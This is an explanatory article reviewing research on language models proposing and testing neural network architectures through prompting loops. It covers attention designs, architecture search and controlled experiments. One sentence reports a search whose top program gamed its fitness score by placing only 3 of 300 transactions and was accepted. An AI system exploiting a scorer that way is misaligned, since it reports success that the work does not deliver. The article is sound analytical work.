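# Can language models autonomously generate novel AI architectures through iterated prompting?

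## What counts as an architecture, a prompt and a research loop

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and almost every one in wide use is based on the transformer, a design from 2017. Researchers have looked for better designs ever since, mostly by hand. In the past few years, some have used language models for part of that search. They ask a model to propose a new design, train a small network with that design, and include the result in the next prompt. People disagree about whether this procedure can produce a new design that works, and about how much the repetition adds to a single well-written prompt.

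Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt "design a better AI than the transformer". Within minutes, it may reply with a page of prose about memory and efficiency, or with a hundred lines of Python that define a network. Neither reply shows that the model has designed a better AI. The code may not run. If it runs, the network may not learn, or may learn worse than a transformer trained with the same amount of computation. Even if the network beats the transformer, someone may have already published the design. To find out, a person or a program has to run the code, train both the network and a transformer, and search the literature.

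### The transformer block

An architecture is the plan of a neural network, which specifies the operations the network applies to its input, their order, and how they connect. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most of the architecture is a stack of similar units called blocks. Each block transforms the vectors and passes them to the next, and the output of the last block gives a probability for every possible next token. Most automated searches redesign only the block or a part of it, including Genesys and ASI-Arch, which each covered more than a thousand designs.

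A transformer block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one (softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the values. A pronoun can therefore draw on a noun forty words back whose key matches its query. The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It widens the token's vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and narrows the vector again. The 7.39-billion-parameter model in *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) stacks 32 of these blocks, and its feed-forward layers widen each vector from 4,096 entries to 11,008.

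Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one that assigns equal probability to 20 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, but two scores are comparable only if they use the same test text and the same vocabulary.

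### Linear attention as a fixed-size memory

Attention takes a lot of compute and memory on long texts because the model has to keep the key and value of every earlier token. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length while the model reads a prompt, and the stored keys and values grow in proportion to the length while it writes. The ZGCM Team calculated that, at 256,000 tokens, a version of their model with ordinary attention in all 32 layers needs 32 GiB for this storage, while a version of similar size with linear attention in 21 of its 28 layers needs 7 GiB.

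Linear attention replaces the growing list with a single matrix S whose size never changes. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) reduces the idea to one equation for writing and one for reading:

Write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Read: oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

At each token the model adds the product of the key and the value to the matrix. To read from the matrix, the model multiplies it by the query, which gives a sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is ordinary attention without the softmax, and the matrix stays the same size no matter how many tokens the model processes.

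The drawback is that the entries become hard to tell apart. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measured how many stored pairs such models can retrieve and found that the number grows roughly in line with the size of the matrix, while adding parameters elsewhere helps comparatively little. This is probably why no leading developer relies on linear attention alone. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models in September 2026, and all of them could still look up individual tokens. Several, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, use three linear layers for each layer of token lookup.

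Much of the design work goes into deciding what to remove from the matrix. DeltaNet, from 2021, first reads what the matrix already holds under the current key and subtracts a share of it, set by βₜ, before it writes the new value:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Gated DeltaNet, from 2024, also multiplies the old contents by a factor αₜ, so they fade at a rate that depends on the input. Tan and colleagues list fourteen update rules of this family from 2020 to 2026, and several differ from their nearest relative by one term. A few changed lines of code can therefore amount to a new named architecture, which makes linear attention a convenient target for automated search but also makes novelty hard to judge.

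### What an architecture is not

Changing the weights, training method, data or scaffold can improve an AI system without changing its architecture. The weights are the numbers that training finds, and two networks with the same architecture can have quite different weights. The training method includes the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The data is the text the network learns from. The scaffold is the ordinary software around a finished model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count prompts, tools, memory stores and stopping rules as part of the scaffold. By their definition, a model that answers once is not an agent, but the same model inside a loop with tools and memory is.

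Counting other parts of a training recipe as architecture can badly distort a result. The ZGCM Team estimate that their recipe reaches a given training loss about 4.2 times as fast as a conventional one. They attribute a factor of 1.4 to the layout of the attention layers, 1.1 to the placement of the normalization steps, 1.5 to the number format and supporting systems, and 1.8 to the optimizer. Only the first two are architectural, and together they give a speedup of about 1.5 times.

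Researchers have two ways to avoid crediting an architecture with gains that came from something else, such as the training recipe. One is to let the search change only the architecture. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched over programs that "only specify model architectures and nothing else". The other is to test afterwards where the gains came from. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model proposes each network together with a training recipe, and the researchers ran separate controls before attributing the gains mainly to the architecture.

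A new design needs a baseline, an existing design that it must beat under the same conditions, ideally with the same amount of training computation. Full-size training runs take too much computation to repeat for every idea, so researchers first test candidates at a proxy scale, with small networks or short runs, and train only the best ones at larger scale. This assumes that the ranking at small scale holds at large scale, which is sometimes false. For example, So and colleagues found that a wider feed-forward layer improved results dramatically at about 35 million parameters but helped larger models less.

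### From lists of options to written code

Automated design is older than language models. Neural architecture search, in which an algorithm picks an architecture from a space of options that people defined, goes back to the late 1980s, but it became popular with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016). Zoph and Le trained a small controller network to specify an architecture through a series of choices from short lists, such as a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, "add" or "multiply", and one of four activation functions. They trained each resulting network and used its accuracy as a reward, which made the controller more likely to repeat choices that scored well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The best had an error rate of 4.47%, which fell to 3.65% after they added 40 filters to each of its layers,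 compared with 3.74% for the best comparable human design. On Penn Treebank, a small text collection, a memory cell from the search reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model.

White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of more than 1,000 papers, say that hand-picked lists of options make good designs easier to find but truly novel ones less likely. The search by So and colleagues was much more open, with basic operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication as its options. Its fitness score, the number that ranks the candidates, was perplexity after a fixed amount of training. But 78% of random programs the same length as a transformer's broke down within five minutes of training, so the search had to start from copies of the transformer. After about 25,000 candidates, most of the gain came from two small changes: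 squaring the output of the feed-forward layer's activation function, and adding a short convolution (a weighted mix of neighboring tokens) inside attention. At 500 million parameters, the new design matched a standard transformer using about a quarter of the computation.

Language models that write code made the list unnecessary. Chen, Dohan and So (2023), in *EvoPrompting*, wrote that "the LM's vocabulary replaces the search space": any network that someone can express in Python is within reach. Their prompt held two earlier programs, each under a heading with its size and accuracy, and then a third heading with slightly better numbers and nothing beneath it. The model filled the gap. The researchers trained and scored the results, put the best into the next prompts, and over ten rounds generated 1,600 programs. On a benchmark of 30 algorithmic reasoning tasks, the designs beat the best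 existing model on 21. Prompting with examples but without the evolutionary rounds did poorly. (The method was not pure prompting, because between rounds they also trained a short numerical prefix to the prompt.)

Human bias remains even without the list, because language models learn what a network looks like from code that people wrote. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that current models still struggle to write complex architectures that run, and that their proposals often lean toward a narrow set of familiar patterns.

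### A ladder of procedures

"Asking a language model to design an architecture" can mean at least five things, and evidence that a model can do one is weak evidence that it can do the others.

| Procedure | What the model receives | What happens between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | The request | Nothing; there is one answer |
| Many independent requests | The same request each time | Nothing; researchers test all the answers at the end and keep the best |
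| Revision without running anything | The request and its own last answer | The model criticizes and rewrites; no code runs |
| Research loop | The request, earlier designs and their test results | Software builds, trains and scores each design |
| Research loop with lasting memory and several agents | A selection from the whole history, often with published papers | As in the research loop, with separate agents to propose, write code and review |

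Iterated prompting covers the last three rows. Notation simplified from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) shows how revision differs from a research loop. Let x be the request, yₖ the k-th answer and R(y) the outcome of testing an answer. An independent request draws yₖ from x alone. Revision draws it from x and yₖ₋₁. A research loop draws it from x, yₖ₋₁ and R(yₖ₋₁), and R is the only term that brings in information from outside the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found that the gains from revision without R are limited or unstable, and that some reported gains came from correct answers that had leaked into the feedback.

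A loop that makes 200 designs will usually beat one request because it has 200 chances, so independent requests need their own row. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) points out that earlier work tended to assume, without testing, that refinement beats repeated asking. A fair test is awkward to set up because a loop's prompts carry old programs and grow as the run goes on. In the runs that *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) replayed, a proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. The same number of tokens allowed roughly six times as many attempts with independent requests.

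The system of Jeong and colleagues is an example of the bottom row. A planning agent proposes up to eight networks at a time, a second agent writes the code, and a third can examine the data. After each round is scored, the planner receives the updated ranking, records which ideas helped and which did not, and bases its next proposals on those notes.

### Three tests

A claim that a language model has invented an architecture contains three claims, and a design can pass on one while failing on another.

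The design has to work, meaning it beats a baseline on a stated measure, at a stated size, with a matched training budget. A high fitness score is not enough. In a scheduling task from the replayed runs, the best program scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring software accepted it.

The architecture also has to be new, but there is no agreed threshold for novelty. So and colleagues' search found a squared activation function. Other researchers had already studied functions of that type, but to the team's knowledge, nobody had shown that one helps in a transformer. Zoph and Le's memory cell outperformed the standard one, the LSTM, but its first few steps closely resembled the LSTM's. Using a known part in a new place is novel enough by the standard that human papers usually meet, but not for someone who wants an operation that nobody had thought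 of.

Finally, the model has to have found the architecture autonomously, and published scales differ on what that requires. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for systems whose results shape their next step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) places such a system at level 3 of 5 if its question and set of experiments were fixed beforehand, and reserves the top level for systems that can also identify important problems themselves. The same research loop can therefore be "fully autonomous" on one scale and level 3 on the other. It is more informative to list what people supplied: the goal, the starting designs, the scaffold, the fitness score, the computing budget, and the decision about which result to report. Autonomy can also vary within one project. Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated their own AI agents as more autonomous in running experiments,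 monitoring and deployment than in designing the architecture, which still depended more on human judgment.

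## Why one request may not be enough

The main argument for iteration is that nobody can reliably tell how well an architecture will train by reading its code. If so, a single untested design is a guess, and there is no reliable way to know whether it is good without testing it. One request could still produce a good design, though, and newer models have weakened the argument's premise.

### What the code shows

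Without running a network's code, a careful reader can check that the matrices fit together, count the parameters, estimate the compute needed per token, and spot errors such as letting the network see the token it is supposed to predict. Judging how quickly the network will learn is much harder, because training makes many thousands of small adjustments to the weights, and their combined effect depends on the optimizer, the data and the size of the network as well as on the design.

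*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a test of a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped in other training setups, so a simple method that averages the most similar past experiments predicted that the variant would lower prediction error by 0.018 bits per byte. It instead raised the error by 0.036 on Nanochat, a small open-source language model whose recipe already included Muon. An optimizer is not part of the architecture, but the effect of a new architectural block can also depend on the setup it is added to.

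Experienced researchers also do poorly at this kind of prediction. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), five researchers voted on each of 45 hard pairs of ideas from published papers about language models, choosing the idea they thought had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Most of the researchers had published on the topic, but the majority vote was right for only 22 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing. The sample is small, and the topics included alignment and agents as well as efficient and long-context models, so this is only indirect evidence about architectures.

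### What a single request lacks

Unlike a single request, a research loop can test candidate architectures, choose among them, fix faulty code, keep track of failures, and devote more resources to promising designs.

Test results matter most because the loop depends on them to select the best of many designs. With enough selection, even a model that is poor at designing architectures can make progress.

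In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) built what they called the first practical self-programming AI. They trained a small language model to make nearly random edits to code for networks like itself, such as widening a feed-forward layer from 1,024 entries to 1,331. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote eight edited versions of its own source code. The software discarded any version that crashed, trained the others briefly on 1,024 examples, and kept the best one, or the original if none beat it. The researchers then used the same method to design image classifiers, starting from a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 20% to 70%, still far below the best results of the time. Trying more candidates per round helped a lot, while the number of rounds mattered less. The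 system mainly changed the number and size of standard layers and invented no new operations. Because its edits were close to random, the improvement came mostly from selecting the best versions.

Repair matters because a small coding mistake can make a good idea fail. Suppose a design has 20 parts and a model writes each one correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the program is correct only 54% of the time. In a loop, the software can return the error message and the model can fix the faulty line. With a single request, a user whose program fails may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad.

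A record of past experiments, including failures, helps a language model choose what to try next. Wang and colleagues ran five trials of eight rounds each on a model with 100 million parameters. In each round, Claude Opus 5 picked three of sixteen new candidate changes to test. When it started with the results of 244 earlier experiments on the same model, the best change it found gave a 15.8% larger gain than when it started with none. When it started with the same number of results from four other setups, the gain was 11.6% larger than with none.

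Finally, a loop can test most designs briefly and only a few at length. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours of computing. A loop could train 100 designs for one hour each, the best ten for 10 hours each and the best one for the full 100 hours, for a total of 300 hours. Fully testing all 100 designs would take 10,000 hours. As with any test at proxy scale, this works only if the designs that rank highest early would also rank highest after a full test.

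### One hundred proposals at 2%

Suppose, for illustration, that a single request has a 2% chance of producing a proposal that beats the baseline. If the model makes 100 independent proposals, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one beats the baseline is about 87%.

But without test results, someone with 100 programs can only pick one at random. On average two of the programs are winners, so a random pick is a winner 2% of the time, the same as with a single request. The extra 99 proposals are useful only to someone who can tell the good ones from the bad ones, and that takes a lot of computing time. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues on the 100-million-parameter model, the average test took about 18 hours on an H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. At that rate, 100 tests would take about 1,800 chip-hours, for a model far smaller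 than any commercial one.

The assumption that the proposals are independent is also optimistic. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* reported that language models tend to propose designs from a narrow set of familiar patterns. If the 100 proposals are variations on ten ideas, and all versions of an idea win or lose together, the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

| Different ideas among 100 proposals | Chance of at least one winner |
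|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 1 | 2% |

Every row averages two winners per batch. With ten ideas, however, the winners come in groups of ten, so more than four in five batches contain none.

In a loop, later proposals may win more than 2% of the time, because test results can steer the model away from an idea that keeps failing or help it build on a partial success. But showing the model its earlier winners can also make matters worse by encouraging more designs like them. The calculation also assumes that the tests are accurate, and noisy tests produce false winners.

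### Reasoning before the answer

One reply to the argument is that a single request already contains iteration. Current models can reason for minutes or hours before they answer. In that time a model can draft several designs, fix some of their flaws, choose between them and remember what it has rejected. The one proposal the user sees may be the best of fifty. If the model's judgment is good, its final answers could beat the baseline far more often than its first drafts do.

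The model has to judge its drafts without seeing how they perform, and more thinking seems to improve that judgment only a little. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of 160 changes to the 100-million-parameter model, then compared its ranking with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order, was 0.61 at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.65 at the highest. At the lowest effort, adding the results of earlier experiments to the prompt raised it to 0.89. They also compared 13 language models, and the weakest one with past results (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest one without them (0.62).

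Wen and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-4.1 to pick the better of two research ideas. Training on the actual outcomes raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%. Training it on the written reasoning behind its own correct predictions left it at 48%. They suspect that this reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right, because the model had started close to chance.

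Neither experiment measured how much a model's own designs improve when it thinks for longer. Reasoning might help more with inventing a design than with predicting how someone else's will perform. But a model choosing among its own drafts has to make the same kind of prediction, so these results suggest a limit on how much it can improve its designs by thinking alone.

### Predicting results without running the experiment

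A more serious reply is that a good enough predictor could replace many of the tests. Wen and colleagues built one from their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and software that searched for relevant earlier papers. They trained the model on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea newer than the model's training data. It picked the better idea 77% of the time. General-purpose models such as o3 stayed near 50% even with the same search software, although the scoring was strict and counted a prediction as wrong if the model changed its answer when the two ideas swapped places. On the 45 pairs that the researchers had judged, the fine-tuned system got 29 right, while the human vote got 22. On unpublished ideas, which could not have leaked into its training data, its accuracy was 63.6%.

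*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at comparing ideas. It does not measure how much these models would help someone choose which ideas to test.

An accuracy of 77% would shorten a search but not make it unnecessary. If it carried over to the illustrative 100 proposals, two of them winners, each winner would rank below about 23 of the 98 losers on average, compared with 49 in a random order. Someone who tested the designs in the predicted order would find a winner sooner, but would usually have to test several losers first.

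More recent models can make useful predictions without any special training. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 choose three changes out of 16 and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. On the 100-million-parameter model, random choices fell short by 0.0132 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.0028 for Opus 5 without past results and 0.0007 with them. So most of its advantage over chance came from general knowledge and a description of the experiment. Without past results, Opus 5 also predicted a loss of 0.035 for the Muon variant that had misled the simpler method, close to the measured loss of 0.036. This is strong evidence against the claim that reading a proposal reveals almost nothing about how it will perform.

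It is less clear that such a predictor would work for a new architecture. The changes that Opus 5 ranked ranged from training settings to architectures, and the averages do not separate them. Past results from other setups also do not always help. They improved the choice of experiments for four of five small language models, but not for the fifth, Marin. Designs unlike anything in the records are the hardest to predict, and they are what someone asking for a novel architecture wants. The predictor also relies on experiments that people have already run, and the full collection of 2,653 took 171,862 hours of H100 time.

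### One prompt can start many experiments

The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much iteration took place. An agent given a single prompt to find a better block, along with a cluster of chips and a week to use them, may write, train and compare hundreds of networks before it replies. Someone else might send a chatbot 100 messages asking it to improve a design that neither of them ever runs, so there are no test results to guide the changes.

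A fairer comparison would count the experiments a system ran, the computation it used, and the results it received before its final answer. If a "single request" can be one made to the agent with the cluster, one request can be enough, but only because the agent runs the tests itself.

### Why mathematics is different

Mathematics seems to offer the best evidence that one prompt can produce original work. In October 2026 OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all came from one agent and one prompt, while its earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had taken 10,000 agents.

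A single prompt could still involve a lot of work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert this to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. A single proposal in the evolutionary searches described earlier used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, so one of these mathematical prompts may have used as many tokens as 25 to more than 1,000 proposals. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go or iteratively. Outsiders have little evidence on this, since OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

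A model writing a proof has an advantage over one designing an architecture, because a proof contains the evidence for its own claim. A mathematician can check it line by line, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The model can also check its steps as it works, so a long period of reasoning can catch real errors. None of these checks requires training a network. The code of a new architecture contains no comparable evidence that the network will learn well.

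A low success rate is also much less of a problem when results are easy to check. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The others still need human readers, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. But a reader needs only the text to check a proof. If 9% of 4,000 proposed architectures were better than the transformer, finding them would mean training thousands of networks, or using a predictor to rule out most of the candidates.

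Marcus also asked whether we can infer anything about other fields from success in a field with reliable checks. For architectures, the answer depends on the claim. Someone could prove that a faster procedure gives exactly the same output as an existing attention layer, and nobody would need to train a network to confirm it. But a new update rule for linear attention changes what the network computes, and a proof about its compute or memory use would not show that the network predicts text better.

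### What the argument establishes

Anyone who claims that a model has found a better architecture needs evidence of the architecture's performance, but this does not prove that one request must fail. A model could produce an excellent design at the first attempt, and a fair comparison with a transformer could then confirm its quality without contributing to the design.

How often one request is enough depends on the model's hit rate, the share of its proposals that beat the baseline, which need not be 2%. If half of them did, one request would succeed half the time, and four independent requests would include a winner 94% of the time. A long search might still find a better winner, but it wouldn't be needed to find one. The hit rate also depends on the baseline, since a weak one is much easier to beat than a well-tuned transformer. The gain from iteration therefore has to be measured for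 a particular model and task.

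## Experiments that compare one request with repeated attempts

Several research groups have measured this gain, mostly with small image classifiers that train in minutes. They usually report that a loop's best design beats the model's first design by a wide margin. But a loop also gets many more attempts, so a fair control gives the model the same number of independent requests and keeps the best answer. Only two of the experiments below have that control, one from 2023 with an old model and one with GPT-5, and the loop produced the better design in both.

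### Plain prompting with 1,600 attempts

Chen and colleagues ran their evolutionary loop with a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Their first task was MNIST-1D, a smaller dataset modeled on the well-known MNIST handwritten digits. Each example in it is 40 numbers. The search started from four networks written by people. Its fitness score combined a network's error with its number of parameters, so a design could score better by being more accurate or smaller.

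In the control, PaLM wrote as many programs as in the loop, but every prompt showed two of the four starting networks and none of PaLM's earlier programs. The loop found better combinations of size and accuracy. Many of its 20 best networks were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the other methods and still made fewer errors. The number of attempts cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in the control and the loop.

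The researchers also removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. In one version, they chose the examples for the next prompt at random from the earlier designs instead of using the best ones. That search stopped improving after about 200 designs and did no better than plain prompting, so repetition without selection did not help. In another version, the closest to pure iterated prompting, the loop still selected the best designs, but the researchers did not retrain the numerical prefix to the prompt between rounds. It kept improving for much longer than the random version but finished well short of the full method.

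On the benchmark of algorithmic tasks, the search redesigned only one component of an existing network, starting from nine variants of that component. The loop again beat its controls, though the results varied more. Some of the successful changes were very small. One design halved certain values and averaged them instead of taking their maximum, and accuracy on the quicksort task rose from 64.6% to 85.2%.

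Chen and colleagues concluded that language models do poorly at this task with prompting alone. That was fair for PaLM, but it is weak evidence about current models, which write working code far more reliably and can reason at length before they answer.

### A loop with a memory of five attempts

Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, built a loop that can run on a single gaming graphics card. In each round, the language model receives the code of the best network so far, along with suggestions for improving it, and writes a complete new image classifier. Software builds the network and passes a dummy image through it to catch crashes. If it doesn't crash, the software trains it for one epoch (a single pass through the training images) and measures its accuracy.

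The language model then critiques its own work, using a different prompt that contains the best code and its score, the newest code and its score or error message, and notes on the last five attempts. Each note records a problem with an earlier design, the change that the model suggested, and what happened. For example, a note might say that a network was too shallow, that the model suggested two more layers, and that the new code crashed. The model uses this information to write a diagnosis and new suggestions, and the next round begins. Older notes drop out, so the prompt does not keep growing over 2,000 rounds.

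The researchers tested three language models on three sets of photographs. The first number in each cell below is the accuracy of the first working design, and the second is the best accuracy in the whole run.

| Model | Rounds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 2,000 | 28.2% → 69.2% | 5.0% → 29.2% | 46.7% → 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 | 50.0% → 71.5% | 27.0% → 29.6% | 23.0% → 54.6% |
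| GLM-5 | 100 | 43.2% → 62.0% | 19.1% → 24.8% | 41.1% → 58.3% |

DeepSeek-Coder had the largest gain, 41 points on CIFAR-10, but that gain depends heavily on how good the run's first design happened to be. Qwen gained only about half as much and still ended with the better network because its first design was much better.

The study compares the network from a single request with the best network from a long run, in which DeepSeek-Coder produced 1,519 working networks for CIFAR-10. It has no control that takes the best of many independent requests, so some of the 41-point difference could come from the number of attempts alone. If independent requests produced networks with normally distributed accuracy, a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 1,519 would reach about 62% on average, which would account for 34 of the 41 points. The real spread could be much narrower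 or wider, and measuring it would require a run of independent requests.

The control favors the single request in one respect, because it leaves out programs that failed. Only 376 of Qwen's 2,000 programs for CIFAR-10 worked, so a single request to Qwen would probably have produced nothing usable.

### What happened without the memory

Gu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-Coder without the notes on past attempts, and separately without the best design in the prompt. They report that both searches stagnated or got worse, and that neither beat the single-request result.

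Their data contradict this for CIFAR-10. The run without the notes produced a network that was about 66% accurate, far above the single request's 28.2% and only about three points below the full loop's best. The researchers call this an incidental discovery that the search soon lost. But software can save the best network from any run, so the worse networks that followed don't matter to someone who wants one good network. Judged by the best network from each version, the notes improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points, with each version run only once.

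The way designs changed over time is better evidence that the loop helps. If every request were independent, later designs would be no better on average than earlier ones, and the rank correlation between round number and accuracy would be near zero. For DeepSeek-Coder on CIFAR-10 it was 0.75, so the model's networks tended to improve as the run went on. This doesn't show that the model learned from its failures, since it could also have made small changes to the best design in its prompt. For Qwen on CIFAR-100 the correlation was only 0.04, so its small gain there may well be what 1,064 working designs would have produced by chance.

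### Retraining the model on its own designs

A loop can also store what it has found in the language model's weights. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) gave DeepSeek-Coder-7B the same prompt in each of 22 cycles and retrained the model after each cycle. The prompt asked for an image classifier with at most 500,000 parameters. Software trained each working network for one epoch, then kept those that exceeded 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and were not near-copies of earlier code. Over the 22 cycles, 455 of these designs were added to the retraining data. This is a kind of research loop, but it is not iterated prompting, because the prompts carry nothing from one cycle to the next.

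The first cycle shows how much selection can achieve without feedback. The model wrote 50 programs, of which 22 worked. Those 22 averaged 28.1% accuracy and the best reached 47.8%, so picking the best gained about 20 percentage points over the average. The best network in the study, from cycle 18, reached 64.0%, so retraining and further attempts together added about 16 points to the first cycle's best.

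Average accuracy is a better measure of whether the model improved, because more attempts alone do not tend to raise an average. Average accuracy rose from 28.1% to 51.0% by cycle 18, and the share of working networks above 40% accuracy rose from one in 22 to 97%. The averages also rose on CIFAR-100 (from 9.0% to 20.5% over the 22 cycles) and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (from 51.0% to 70.5%). This is good evidence that retraining changed what the model tends to write.

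The improvement stopped after cycle 18, though most of it remained. In cycle 22, the average on CIFAR-10 was 49.5%, and 93% of working networks exceeded 40%. But the best network of that cycle reached only 57.6%, and 41.8% of programs worked, slightly fewer than at the start. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to its own output.

The control without iteration has exactly the same success rate and average accuracy as the first cycle. It appears to cover the same 50 programs, so it cannot show how well the original model would have done with as many attempts as the full run.

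### A better single request

The size of a loop's advantage also depends on how good the single request is. Duvvuri, Vysyaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation*, tested this without feedback. In each prompt, they gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder a reference network and one to six further examples, all with their accuracies, and asked it to combine the best features. They trained 1,900 of the resulting networks for one epoch each.

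Prompts with three further examples produced the highest average accuracy over six image datasets, 53.1%, versus 51.5% with one. Nearly all of that gain came from CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 14.5% to 26.1%. The difference was less than two points on each of the other five datasets, and the shorter prompt did better on three of them. The averages also come from very different numbers of networks, 103 with three examples and 1,268 with one.

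Longer prompts did worse. With five examples the average fell to 43.0%, and with six, only 7 of 3,394 requests produced a valid network. This decline probably applies only to this model and setup, though if it were general, it would be a serious problem for any loop that puts its earlier designs in the prompt. Duvvuri and colleagues estimate that one network takes about 500 tokens, so even their longest prompts held only about 3,500 tokens of examples, while the evolutionary searches described earlier used at least 16,000 tokens for every proposal.

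### How far a first design gets

AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, divides the work between a language model and conventional neural architecture search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first runs a research loop of up to 160 tests, and the best network becomes the "seed". Claude then splits the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, an evolutionary algorithm tests up to 160 combinations of these alternatives without using Claude.

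On 17 tasks, with data ranging from photographs to heart recordings and DNA, the complete system beat the best published result on 11, and the seed alone did so on 10. Claude had already tested many networks before it arrived at the seed, so the seed's results don't show what a single request can achieve. For six tasks, the researchers also report how well Claude's first working design did after full training. The numbers below are error rates in percent, except for Darcy Flow, a physics problem with its own error measure. Lower is better throughout.

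| Task | First design | Seed, after the loop | After conventional search | Best published baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 77.32 | 45.08 | 38.71 | 48.23 |
| CIFARTile | 69.64 | 11.20 | 8.48 | 7.72 |
| Chesseract | 44.57 | 33.84 | 31.39 | 31.17 |
| NinaPro | 13.81 | 8.35 | 8.04 | 6.37 |
| Language | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 2.08 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The first design beat the best published baseline on only one of the six tasks, Language, which involves recognizing the language of a few short words. It also beat every later design on that task. The loop had chosen a different network because it scored better on the validation data, the examples set aside for comparing candidates, but it did not keep that advantage on the final test.

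On the other five tasks, the loop helped a great deal. In CIFARTile, the network sees four small photographs and must count how many different kinds of object they show. The first design was wrong 69.64% of the time, compared with 75% for random guessing among the four possible answers. The loop reduced the error rate to 11.20%. A better training recipe alone does not account for this improvement, because when Claude kept its first architecture and used 160 tests to improve only the recipe, the error rate was still 57.23%.

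Like the feedback-memory study, this one has no run of 160 independent requests. The first CIFARTile design may have been unusually poor by chance, and the best of 160 might have come close to the seed without any feedback. The table shows that one request was usually not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from the test results in Claude's prompts.

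Conventional search usually added less than the loop. When the researchers repeated the whole process ten times on these six tasks, conventional search, the last step, produced a statistically significant improvement on three. On Spherical, it reduced the average error from 47.4% to 45.2%, a much smaller gain than in the main run. But when the researchers used three Claude models to compare a longer loop with a switch to conventional search once the loop stopped improving, the switch gave a better network for the same number of tests for several combinations of task and model. Claude found good designs quickly but then stopped finding improvements, while the evolutionary algorithm could systematically try combinations of parts.

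The whole process cost about $58 per task on average, of which $13 went to Claude and the rest to computing.

### From small experiments to frontier models

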